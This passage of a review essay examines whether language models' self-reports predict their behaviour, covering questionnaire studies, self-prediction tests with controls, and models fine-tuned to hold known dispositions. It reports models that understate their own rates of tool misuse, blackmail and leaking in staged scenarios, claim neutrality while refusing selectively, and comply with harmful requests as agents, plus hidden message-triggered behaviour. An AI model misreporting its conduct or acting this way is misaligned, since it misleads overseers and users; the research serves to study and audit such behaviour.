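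Among the volitional tasks, the link survived best for honesty, with an average correlation of .53, but the results varied widely by model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations between .86 and .97, while seven of the other eight models were at .15 or below. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the link survived because models that endorse calibrated confidence more strongly also adjust their confidence more reliably. That explanation fits their figures poorly, because the .53 comes from comparisons within each model and they found no reliable relation between models in their regression. A model could also score well by endorsing whichever policy was closer to a fixed habit. Its self-description would then be correct but not necessarily grounded. Researchers could test whether it was grounded only by changing the habit, as steering experiments on risk-taking do.

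Across all four tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link in separate sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell slightly from .75 to .65, and Llama 3.3 70B rose from .38 to .66. Qwen3 235B, which had stood out in Han's study, fell from .72 to −.14.

Weak matching between the separate sessions is not the main explanation for these results. Matched runs shared only a temperature, a random seed and a short system prompt. Personas gave them more in common, and the correlation between a model's Openness scores in matched sessions rose from .01 to .61. But the link between self-report and behaviour only reached .09 for sycophancy, and it fell to .38 for honesty.

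The findings also apply to a model playing a particular character. The prompts for the specific questionnaire, the card game and the dilemmas told the model to answer as a study participant and not to mention being an AI. A chat assistant speaking as itself might give more settled answers about how it treats users, or more stock ones.

### Why the implicit-bias result is upside down

In both kinds of session, stronger intentions on implicit bias went with behaviour that fitted the policy less well. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with a finding that people sometimes show stronger stereotyped associations when they are trying hardest to suppress them. They suggest that safety training taught the models to express unbiased intentions without removing the associations they had learned from text. On this reading, the intention and the bias both come from training, and the intention doesn't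 cause the bias. They cite the stability of the pattern across sessions as evidence for a shared cause.

The scoring offers a simpler explanation for much of the negative correlation. Suppose a model always sorts words in a strongly stereotyped way, with a bias of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its behaviour then scores 0.1 for fit with the unbiased policy and 0.9 for fit with the intuitive policy. If the model rates its intention to sort without bias at 6 out of 7 and its intention to sort intuitively at 3, the correlation between intention and fit is perfectly negative, although the model's behaviour never changed. The real models came close to this pattern, since their bias was high and hardly changed with the policy. When the researchers used the raw bias scores and compared matched runs, only a weak correlation of .16 remained.

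The models' self-reports still didn't match their behaviour. They endorsed unbiased sorting and then sorted by stereotype, whether or not the questionnaire was in view. There is much weaker evidence that a model becomes more biased as its intention to be unbiased grows. The prompt also gave models no acceptable way to decline, because it required them to assign each word to one of two groups and forbade any other text. Even a model that would otherwise have rejected the exercise as meaningless had to give an answer that could count as biased.

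### Allowing "it depends"

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how much such forced choices affect the comparison. They used 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To measure stated preferences, they asked 24 models which value in each possible pair should generally take priority. To measure revealed preferences, they gave the models 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions, each of which served certain values. Each measure produced a ranking of the 16 values, and they calculated the correlation between the two.

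They then varied whether a model could answer "equal" or "it depends".

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models; about .2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May be neutral | Must choose | Markedly higher; about .7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May be neutral | May be neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

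A researcher using only the first design might conclude that Llama 3.1 405B hardly acts on its stated values, while one using only the second might conclude that it mostly does. The choice of design also affects whether agreement seems to improve with capability. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, it did in the second design (.58), but not in the first (−.20) or the third (−.04).

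The differences come largely from how Mahajan and colleagues treated neutral answers. They excluded them and built each ranking from the remaining choices, because keeping the neutral answers would have left many values tied. This probably helped in the abstract questions. If a model has no real preference between creativity and adaptability but must choose one, something as trivial as the order of the options may decide which. Dropping the comparisons in which the model has no preference leaves those in which it has a clear priority. This removed a large share of the data, as the models gave neutral answers to between 48 and 100 per cent of the abstract questions.

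In the dilemmas, excluding "it depends" answers can remove nearly all the data, and the choices that remain may not be typical. Suppose privacy is at stake in 1,000 dilemmas, and a model that has to choose favours privacy in 600. When "it depends" is allowed, the model gives that answer in 950 dilemmas and decides only the 50 that seem clear-cut, favouring privacy in 15. Privacy's success rate falls from 60 to 30 per cent, and it could drop from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom, even though the model would still make the same choice in every dilemma if it had to choose. Mahajan and colleagues used a rating system that also accounts for the strength of the opposing value, but it can't recover the 950 missing choices.

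Excluding neutral answers also hides a kind of consistency. If a model says that the priority between honesty and kindness depends on the situation, and then decides each dilemma on its details, its behaviour matches its self-report. A model that answers "it depends" both times is also fully consistent. A correlation of rankings counts neither case as agreement, and Mahajan and colleagues had to leave out models that were neutral more than 99 per cent of the time. They conclude that researchers should model neutral answers instead of discarding them. A study should at least report how often the model was neutral in each half, alongside the correlation for the remaining answers.

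They also listed a model's own ranking of the 16 values in its system prompt while it acted, and told it always to follow the higher-ranked value. This often reduced agreement between its stated values and its behaviour, and did so consistently for the Claude models. Earlier work they cite found gains of about 23 per cent with three values but only 4 per cent with six. These findings limit what the sycophancy result can show. A statement about one policy for the next task can change behaviour a great deal, but a model won't necessarily follow everything about itself in its context window.

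### From stated preference to advice and performance

A model's answer in one session can predict its behaviour in another very well if the two are close enough in content. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested five leading models that they don't name. They asked each model which of two entities it preferred, for all 2,556 pairs of 72 entities to which a user might donate. Then, in entirely separate queries, they observed what the model did when the same entities came up.

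Rankings from the models' paired choices correlated .91 or .92 with the rankings they gave directly, so their preferences were consistent. When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the models' advice followed these preferences almost perfectly, with correlations from .94 to .98. Priming can't explain this result, but the two questions are nearly the same. In both, the model picks one of the same pair. The user also acknowledged when asking for advice that the decision was subjective, which may have led the model to use its own preference.

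Slama and colleagues also measured refusals, which are further from the original question. They counted how many attempts it took to get usable donation advice, and all five models refused more often for entities they preferred less (correlations from .57 to .83). One model gave the need to remain neutral as its reason for 87 to 94 per cent of its refusals, whatever the entities, yet it too refused more often for those it preferred less. This is a more direct mismatch between words and behaviour than most questionnaires have produced, because the claim of neutrality and the refusal are in the same reply. Three other models claimed neutrality in over a quarter of refusals involving the entities they preferred least, but in only 1 or 2 per cent of those involving the entities they preferred most.

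The link almost disappeared when the behaviour measured was how well the models performed a task. In one test, models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the prompt said that correct answers would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred entity would benefit, one tended the other way and two showed no relation. In the clearest case, accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred, a difference of about 64 questions in 9,427. On harder tasks that required tools, such as web research and hacking exercises, Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference, but they used only ten entities per model and warn that they could have missed a small effect.

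These null results don't contradict the models' self-reports, because a stated preference for one entity over another doesn't imply less careful work for the other. A doctor can dislike a patient and still treat them properly. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress preferences in such tasks. To find a conflict, they would have had to ask the models how much the beneficiary affects the quality of their work, and for most of these models "hardly at all" would have been correct.

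Models' answers to questions also predict their behaviour less well in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much models cared about a partner's payoff and about environmental outcomes, first from questions designed to measure preferences and then from the models' choices in strategic games. Every model appeared to care a great deal about the environment when it answered the questions, and substantially less when it played the games.

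### From a chat answer to an agent with tools

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that this problem is worse for agents. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that feeds the model information, gives it tools and turns its output into actions. To infer an agent's behaviour from a questionnaire, a researcher has to assume that the model's answers still hold when it runs inside a scaffold, and that they apply to the situations the agent will meet as well as the ones the questionnaire describes.

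They give two more reasons for doubting the first assumption, besides the scattered information and the wider choice of actions mentioned earlier. First, an agent gets feedback and adapts over many steps, so early events affect later ones, and actions that look harmless on their own may add up to harm. Second, the scaffold changes how the model works through a problem, for example by prompting it to plan or by storing notes. They also point out that a model often answers differently when a researcher rewords the description of a situation. If both descriptions fit the same real situation, at least one of the differing answers must be a wrong prediction.

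Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out when run as agents, even without a jailbreak. In another study they cite, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. These results show that a model's conduct in chat is a poor guide to its conduct with tools. But a refusal in chat is behaviour rather than a self-report, so the results don't show whether a model could predict the difference if a question described the tools, the files and the length of the task. They also cite large gains in capability from scaffolds, which are even weaker evidence about whether a model knows its own tendencies.

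Their argument is strongest against questions that never mention an agent, but it also raises a problem for questions that do. Other companies can build their own scaffolds around the same model, and the model may behave differently in each. "What would you do as an agent?" then has no single correct answer, so an auditor has to name the scaffold as well as the system prompt.

### One session or two

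If an auditor asks the question and runs the test in one session, both have the same context, but the model's answer can influence how it behaves in the test. Separate sessions prevent this, but if the disposition depends heavily on context, the question and the test may no longer concern the same disposition.

An earlier answer can influence a later one even when it isn't about the model itself. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) put a "yes" or "no" to a simple question, such as whether chess is a game, in the model's previous turn and measured how it shifted the answer to a different question. The conversation included no instruction to be consistent. The size and direction of the shift depended on the pair of questions, and the shift also varied with the model's size and training, so an auditor can't measure it once and subtract it from every result.

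Running the test first doesn't help much, because the model can then read its own replies and count how often it gave in. That measures its ability to summarise a transcript, which may be useful, but the auditor won't learn what the model would have predicted beforehand.

Whether to collect self-reports and behaviour in the same session or separate ones depends on where the model will be used. Few users give an assistant a questionnaire about independence before they disagree with it, so to predict how it will respond to them, the auditor needs to measure its behaviour in a session without one. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate sessions for safety tests for this reason. But some agents write down a plan or a set of commitments before they start work. That statement's influence on their later behaviour is part of normal use, so a test that removed it would measure the wrong disposition.

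Language models also allow a design that is impossible with people. An auditor can save a conversation at a chosen point and continue several identical copies of it. Suppose the auditor saves one just after Heron has correctly answered a law question. In the first copy, the auditor asks how often Heron would abandon such an answer if the user objected. In the second, the auditor objects without asking this. The self-report and the behaviour then share the same preceding conversation, and neither can influence the other. In a third copy, the auditor asks the question and then objects. In a fourth, the auditor asks some unrelated questions of about the same length and then objects.

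Over many conversations, Heron might predict that it would give in 5% of the time, then do so 40% of the time in the second copy, 8% in the third and 38% in the fourth. The third copy alone would make the prediction look accurate, but the second shows that it is badly wrong for ordinary users. The fourth shows that the extra conversation explains little of the drop from 40% to 8%, so Heron held firm in the third copy mainly because it had just been asked about holding firm.

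## Self-prediction tests with controls for general knowledge

Suppose Heron had passed the test. In one copy of each conversation it predicts that it would give in 40 times out of 100, and in the untouched copies it gives in about that often. Even so, Heron may not have used any knowledge specific to itself, because 40 might be a fair guess for any chat assistant. Nisbett and Wilson dealt with the same problem in people by asking outsiders to guess.

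A self-prediction test applies that idea to models. Researchers ask a model how it will act on specific items, record what it does on those items in separate sessions, and compare the accuracy of its predictions with that of predictors that have no special access to the model.

The simplest such predictor always gives the same answer. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) point out that if only 5 per cent of edits to a prompt change a model's answer, the model can score 95 per cent by always predicting "no change". They therefore report how far each model beats a dummy predictor that uses only the overall distribution of the model's behaviour. Even strong models make simple mistakes on their benchmark. Adding a short misleading statement to one arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all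 ten, but both models predicted that it would make no difference.

A model that beats the dummy must be using information about the particular item. But another model could read the same item and reach the same conclusion, so most researchers also use other models as controls.

### Training a second model on the same record

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned models to predict their own answers. Each question quoted a prompt and asked for a property of the answer the model would give, such as its second character, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. The model had to respond without writing out any reasoning. After 30,000 training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of prompt rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. Before training it had done little better than guessing the most common answer.

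They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the examples were the only source of information, both models should predict that behaviour about equally well. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. Greater ability can't explain Llama's advantage, because GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately (49.4 per cent) than Llama predicted it (36.6 per cent). More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

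In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and the old ones 21.7 per cent. If it had relied on a memorised description of its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old answers more often than the new ones.

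Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the models could not beat the most-common-answer baseline when predicting properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the length of a response. Training also did not consistently improve the models' performance on broader tests of self-knowledge.

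The most important limit for dispositions is that a test of sycophancy showed no sign of privileged access. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change its answers. Llama was fairly accurate, at 74.5 per cent against a baseline of 50, but GPT-4o, trained on the same task, predicted Llama's reactions with 76.5 per cent accuracy.

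### Comparing a model with its near-twins

GPT-4o may predict Llama badly simply because the two models are very different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a better control is a model as similar to the target as possible. They did no fine-tuning and tested 21 open models, including versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting values.

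For two sentences, *S*₁ and *S*₂, that differ in one grammatical feature, they measured the model's preference directly:

Δdirect = log P(*S*₁) − log P(*S*₂)

A positive Δdirect means that the model assigns *S*₁ the higher probability. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and calculated a similar difference, Δmeta, from the probabilities of its possible replies. If model A has privileged access, its Δmeta should follow its own Δdirect more closely than it follows the Δdirect of a near-twin, model B.

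The correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded .25, and it was not significantly higher than the correlation between twins. Across all pairs, a model's replies fitted another model's probabilities better when the two models were more alike. After the analysis adjusted for similarity, pairing a model with itself gave no extra advantage. A second experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result, even for random sequences of words, where there is no correct answer to make the measures agree. The models judged grammar accurately by both methods, so they had not simply misunderstood the questions.

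The questions are imperfect as a matched probe, though, because "Which sentence is better English?" is about English rather than the model's probabilities. Even a model with complete access to those probabilities could reasonably answer from what it has learned about grammar instead. The result is strong evidence that linguists can't treat such answers as a readout of a model's probabilities, but weaker evidence about what the model would say if asked which sentence it was more likely to write.

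The near-twin control also sets a standard that self-simulation may be unable to meet. If A predicts itself by running the prompt internally, it will predict a near-twin almost as well, because the twin would give nearly the same answer. Lindsey reads Binder's and Song's results together in roughly this way, arguing that models predict themselves better than they predict others because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show they are aware of their own processing. Singh and colleagues make a related point with sentiment analysis, which isn't usually considered introspection even though the model uses its hidden states to judge whether a text is positive.

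Later experiments have had mixed results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that fine-tuned models explained their own computations better than other models did, including more capable ones. Explanations were also more accurate when the explaining model was more similar to its target, as Song, Mahowald and Hu would expect. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour more than explanations from a different model family did, even when the explaining model from that family was stronger. Those comparisons did not include very similar models, so similarity could still explain the advantage.

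Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested how prompt edits affected behaviour found in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the function's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of such edits on themselves and on each other. After training on the same data, each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did. Zeng and colleagues also improved self-prediction by training models from three families, but found no consistent sign that the improvement came from privileged access.

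### A stricter definition of privileged access

Researchers must also specify what resources the outsider in a control may use. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define introspection as a process that gives an AI information about its internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The third party has no special knowledge of the situation. They give the example of a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The report depends causally on the patient's temperature, but anyone in the room could have made it.

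They applied this to Comșa and Shanahan's example, in which Gemini inferred its sampling temperature from its own text. Four models wrote sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2 and, after each one, judged whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than they judged another model's from its sentence, and neither judgement was more accurate than chance.

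Song, Lederman and colleagues cite Binder's experiment as evidence that larger, fine-tuned models may have privileged access. But if their definition is read literally, it is doubtful that even this experiment shows privileged access. The answers were short, so anyone able to run Llama on the quoted prompt could find out what it would say much more reliably than by asking it to predict its answer, and with about as much computation. Binder and colleagues concede that, for this reason, their tasks have no practical use.

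Self-report is more likely to meet the definition when the question is about a disposition. Measuring how often Heron gives in takes hundreds of conversations, but asking Heron takes only one. If Heron could state its rate more accurately than an outsider who did equally little work, its self-report would be useful. The outsider's easiest method is to guess what chat assistants usually do, and that guess is the main control in the largest study of self-predicted dispositions so far.

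### Nine evaluations and fifteen ways to predict them

Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves* measured behaviour in nine evaluations. Seven covered giving up correct answers, breaking airline policy, accuracy on exam questions, demographic bias in decisions such as loans, handing customers over to human staff, lying under pressure, and choosing an answer believed to be wrong because it earns more points. The other two covered misuse of forbidden tools and staged scenarios in which an agent could blackmail someone or leak secrets. The 12 model entries are six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models, with each frontier model entered twice, once with reasoning and once without.

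Each evaluation has several conditions, such as the academic subjects in the pushback test. Blandfort and Pawar correlated each method's predicted rates with the measured rates across these conditions. They chose each method's settings using one set of conditions, wrote down 13 expected outcomes, and then scored a frozen test set once. Nine of the expected outcomes occurred, one occurred partly, and three did not occur.

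| What the predictor sees | Whose behaviour the question is about | Who answers | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | The model | .04 |
| A description of the situation | Capable AI agents in general | The model | .16 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | The model itself | The model | .19 |
| The model's rates in other conditions | The model under test | Claude Sonnet 4 | .28 |
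| The exact test items | The model itself | The model | .24 |
| The exact test items | Capable AI agents in general | The model | .28 |
| The exact test items | Each answering model itself | The other models, averaged | .35 |
| Other models' measured rates | No question asked | Nobody | .53 |

In the most generous test, a model saw the items that Blandfort and Pawar had used to measure it. Its predictions correlated .24 with its behaviour, and the typical result was about 27 per cent of the noise ceiling. In the generic-subject control, the model saw the same items but predicted what capable AI agents in general would do, and these predictions correlated .28 with its behaviour. The difference is too small to favour the generic question, but any advantage from asking about "you" is likely to be small, at most about .03 at the upper end of the interval.

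The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at .35. Part of that lead may come from averaging, which cancels individual errors, so it doesn't show that a typical other model's self-predictions match the target's behaviour better than the target's own do. Blandfort and Pawar compared models one to one, which avoids this problem. Each model's answers correlated .27 with its own behaviour and .25 with that of the other models.

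This comparison also guards against a flaw in the generic-subject control. A model asked about AI agents in general might imagine its own reply and report that, in which case both questions would draw on self-knowledge and their equal scores would hide it. But its answers should then fit its own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour, and they fit only slightly better. Blandfort and Pawar also rewrote the instructions so that the word "you" did not appear before the final question. Answers to the two questions still scored almost the same on the development set (.37 for the model itself and .38 for AI assistants in general).

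The models may have a small amount of self-knowledge. After adjusting for the other models' average behaviour, a model's item-informed predictions still had a partial correlation of .12 with its own behaviour, mainly in the tests of demographic bias and sycophancy. But this correlation could also arise if a model interprets the items in a way that the other models' average behaviour doesn't reflect, so it doesn't establish self-knowledge.

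### The flattering shift

Models did give different estimates when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description and 9 points lower when they had the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were higher. A general habit of choosing small numbers can't explain both shifts.

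The table gives the average error of each prediction, in percentage points, when models saw only a description. A negative figure means the prediction was too low.

| Behaviour | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | −8 | +5 |
| Choosing a wrong answer for points | −2 | +31 |
| Misusing forbidden tools | −42 | −35 |
| Blackmail, leaks and similar acts | −33 | −17 |
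| Exam accuracy | −8 | −15 |

"Flattering" describes the difference between the columns, and a flattering self-report isn't always less accurate than the answer to the generic question. Models rated themselves far less likely than other agents to choose wrong answers for points, and their figures for themselves were nearly right. The understatement is serious for tool misuse and the blackmail scenarios, where even the generic question gave figures that were much too low. An auditor therefore can't correct a self-report by adding 15 points. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs replication more than their planned comparisons do.

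### Whether larger models know themselves better

The three frontier models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Four evaluations gave a usable comparison with the smaller models. On these, when the self-reports were based on a description, their correlation with behaviour was only .02 higher for the frontier models (interval −.12 to .17). When they were based on the exact items, the correlation was .36 for the frontier models and .32 for the smaller ones.

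Scale may still make a difference. The data were too uncertain to support Blandfort and Pawar's planned claim that any advantage was smaller than .05. Across the 12 entries, more capable models tended to have better self-reports (a correlation of .48), but with so few entries, such a trend could arise by chance.

The controls showed what accuracy alone could not, that the frontier models' item-informed predictions fitted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Reasoning improved these predictions for two of the three frontier models, and also improved their predictions about AI agents in general. A more capable model may simply be better at working out what an assistant would do with a given item.

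### Right but generic, specific but wrong

A matched probe shows whether a self-report is accurate, and the controls help show what the report is based on. Suppose that Heron gives in on 60 per cent of law questions and 20 per cent of arithmetic questions, while other assistants average 20 per cent on law and 60 per cent on arithmetic. Heron could make three possible predictions about its own behaviour, and each would mean something different.

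| Heron's prediction for law and arithmetic | Accurate? | Specific to Heron? |
|---|---|---|
| 58 and 22 | Yes | Apparently |
| 20 and 60 | No | No |
| 12 and 4 | No, far too low | Possibly |

Heron's prediction of 12 and 4 concerns the right disposition and puts the two subjects in the right order, but the rates are badly wrong. The wrong rates could be a genuine conflict between self-report and behaviour, and the right order could also be a sign that Heron's self-reports track where it is weak. With only two subjects, Heron would get the order right half the time by chance, so a real test needs many more.

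If Heron's own rates were 20 and 60, the same as other assistants', a prediction of 20 and 60 would be correct even if Heron were only describing a typical assistant. A customer could still use that prediction. The risk is that a later update could make Heron's behaviour unusual while Heron still predicts the typical assistant's rates.

As with Nisbett and Wilson's readers, a null result says little about self-knowledge when the subject is typical. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is for a model to know about itself in particular. If *r* is the correlation between its measured rates and the other models' average rates, and *c* is its noise ceiling, then the self-specific share of the reliable variation is

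1 − (*r* / *c*)²

With a ceiling of .90, the share is about 4 per cent if the correlation is .88 and 75 per cent if it is .45.

The actual share was about 4 per cent for exam accuracy, because models largely agree on which subjects are hard, and about 10 per cent for choosing wrong answers to earn points. Even a model with perfect self-knowledge could hardly have predicted either behaviour better than general knowledge would. The share was about 76 per cent for demographic bias and 97 per cent for breaking airline policy, so privileged access could have improved those predictions much more.

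But a large self-specific share doesn't always make a failed prediction informative. In the airline test, the model saw only the opening of a conversation that could run for dozens of steps, and the test set had just seven conditions. A poor prediction might reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long exchange. The strongest negative evidence comes from tests like the one for demographic bias, where models differ and the question contains everything the model will see when it acts. Even in those tests a small self-specific signal remained, so it would be premature to conclude that models know nothing about their own dispositions. The self-specific share also depends on which other models are in the comparison, because adding models very similar to the target would shrink it.

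### The moving target in fine-tuning

If models lack this knowledge, developers could try to teach it. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned each of four models on its own measured behaviour. The models learned to predict how much more often they endorse a behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". This tendency differs considerably between models, so general knowledge is little help in predicting it.

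The training also changed the behaviour that the model was learning to describe, because a model's self-reports and its behaviour come from the same parameters. An auditor therefore has to measure the behaviour again after training. If it has changed, training the model on the new measurements may change it again. The process settles only when the trained model describes its own behaviour correctly.

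| Model | Self-prediction before training | After training, against new behaviour | After training, against old behaviour | Change in behaviour, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | .46 | .93 | .74 | 27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | .76 | .95 | .94 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | .76 | .85 | .95 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −.17 | .72 | .71 | 4 |

The middle columns show correlations for categories of behaviour absent from training. Qwen's predictions fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour, while Llama's fitted the new behaviour better. Blandfort and Pawar say the tuned Llama's predictions partly describe the model before tuning, but these figures show that pattern only for Qwen. Scoring the predictions against the old behaviour would have overrated Qwen and underrated Llama.

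Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. On the test of demographic bias, Llama's self-reports improved by .22 after fine-tuning. Predictions of Llama's behaviour from other models' average behaviour also improved, by .13, although those models had not changed, because Llama had become more like them. So at most .09 of the gain was specific to Llama.

A model's self-reports can keep up with its behaviour when training changes that behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to say how removing a cue from a prompt, such as a hint about the answer, would change their response. The training labels always described the original model. A penalty discouraged the model's behaviour from changing during training, but it changed somewhat anyway. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched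 the new behaviour in 79 per cent of cases for hints in exam questions, 82 per cent for moral judgements and 63 per cent for refusals. Without the penalty, explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how closely the labels still resembled the model's behaviour during training, though one of their experiments suggests that other factors matter too.

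Their models, like Binder's, predicted what would happen with a particular prompt, and this ability may not extend to general dispositions. Blandfort and Pawar gave four models the same kind of training as Binder's. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation between its self-reported rates and its behaviour rose only from .18 to .19. The other three models also improved on single prompts, but this correlation improved little or not at all.

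Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize a reason. A model computes something about its next answer whenever it processes a prompt, so training may only need to connect a report to information that is already there. But no single prompt makes the model compute how often it gives in across hundreds of conversations. If this hypothesis is right, a model should do worse when it sees all the items for a condition at once and estimates an overall rate than when it predicts each item separately and the researcher averages the predictions.

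## Models trained to have a known disposition

An auditor who tests an ordinary model has to discover its disposition before checking what the model says about it. Researchers can avoid this by training a disposition into the model. If they train one copy of a model to take gambles and another to avoid them, they know that the question and the behavioural test should both be about risk-taking. Comparing the copies also controls for guessing, because a guess based on how chat assistants generally behave can't be right about both. The researchers also choose the training text, so they can leave out any sentence that describes the disposition.

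### Training that shows a behaviour without naming it

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a few hundred choices, such as $50 for certain or a 50% chance of winning $100. The assistant always took the riskier option in one dataset and the safer option in the other. Its replies were single letters, and the researchers removed words such as "risk" and "safe" from the questions.

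They then asked each model to describe itself, without showing it any of its choices or letting it reason in writing. Some of the seven questions called for a word and others for a number from 0 to 100. For one indirect question, they told the model that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, then asked something unrelated, such as why cats purr. The models trained on risky choices consistently gave more risk-seeking answers than those trained on safe ones. When asked for one word about its behaviour towards risk, the risk-seeking model answered "bold" 54 per cent of the time and otherwise mostly "aggressive" or "reckless". The risk-averse model always answered "cautious", and GPT-4o without this training gave various answers, most often "balanced". Llama-3.1-70B showed the same difference on six of the seven questions.

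For the behavioural test, the models chose between randomly generated lotteries. The table gives results for models that saw each training example once.

| Training | Average probability of choosing the riskier lottery | Model's rating of its own risk-seeking, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 3 |
| 32 risky choices | 98% | 57 |
| 128 risky choices | 95% | 21 |
| 32 safe choices | 10% | 2 |
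| 128 safe choices | 12% | 3 |

The self-ratings separate the risk-seeking models from the rest, but they are a poor guide to how much risk a model takes. Untrained GPT-4o rated itself about as cautious as the models trained on safe choices, but it chose the riskier lottery roughly five times as often. The two risk-seeking models behaved almost identically, yet one rated itself at 57 and the other at 21. The columns use different scales, so their numbers needn't match, but two models that behave alike should rate themselves similarly.

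Betley and colleagues found better evidence that self-reports reflect the strength of a disposition when they trained many models on the same examples at different learning rates, which control how strongly each example changes the model. Within the two groups, the correlations between self-reported and actual risk-taking were .45 and .67, although the intervals were wide (.03 to .74 and .34 to .86). But a higher learning rate could strengthen the choices and the self-descriptions separately, so the two could be correlated even if neither depended on the other.

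The training also affected what the models said about other people. A model trained to take risks was more likely to say that "my friend Lucy" took them too, though its answers about Lucy changed less than its answers about itself. Betley and colleagues almost eliminated the change in answers about others by adding questions about six other people to the training data, with the assistant answering as untrained GPT-4o would. The correction also worked for people who were not in the training data. Without it, part of what looked like self-knowledge was a change in how the model described people in general.

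Betley and colleagues got similar results with a less obvious disposition. In a game called Make Me Say, the assistant tries to lead the user into saying a secret word without using it first. Models trained on successful games could pick the word from a list of 100 more than 90 per cent of the time. Other models learned one word for the assistant and another for a character called Quanta-Lingua, and usually matched the words correctly. When the alternative was a tempting invented name such as "RingBot", they attributed Quanta-Lingua's word correctly with a probability of .40 and their own with a probability of .18, compared with .01 for untrained GPT-4o in both cases. The researchers suggest that models already have fixed ideas about themselves and none about Quanta-Lingua.

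In a further test, models were trained on conversations in which the assistant's secret word depended on a code in the user's message. They gave a probability of .95 to the statement that their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the message, but models trained on the same conversations with randomly assigned codes gave it .75. A developer who treated "yes" as a sign of a hidden trigger would get many false alarms, and the models couldn't identify the trigger.

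### Reporting numbers that nobody could guess

A model asked whether it is bold or cautious has a good chance of being right by luck. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made the self-fact much more detailed. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between two flats. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the decision-maker took the option with the higher score:

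score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅

Each *x* is the value of an attribute on a common scale, and each *w* is the weight the decision-maker gives that attribute. The researchers drew the weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character and never showed the models the weights.

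They then gave the models new choices and estimated the weights the models were using. These estimates correlated .84 with the intended weights for GPT-4o and .87 for the smaller model, so the training had worked. In separate sessions, they asked each model to imagine making such a choice and state how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The stated weights correlated .54 and .50 with the weights in use. Before training, the same models stated weights that correlated only .10 and −.01 with the weights the trained models used, so ordinary ideas about what people want in a flat don't explain the result.

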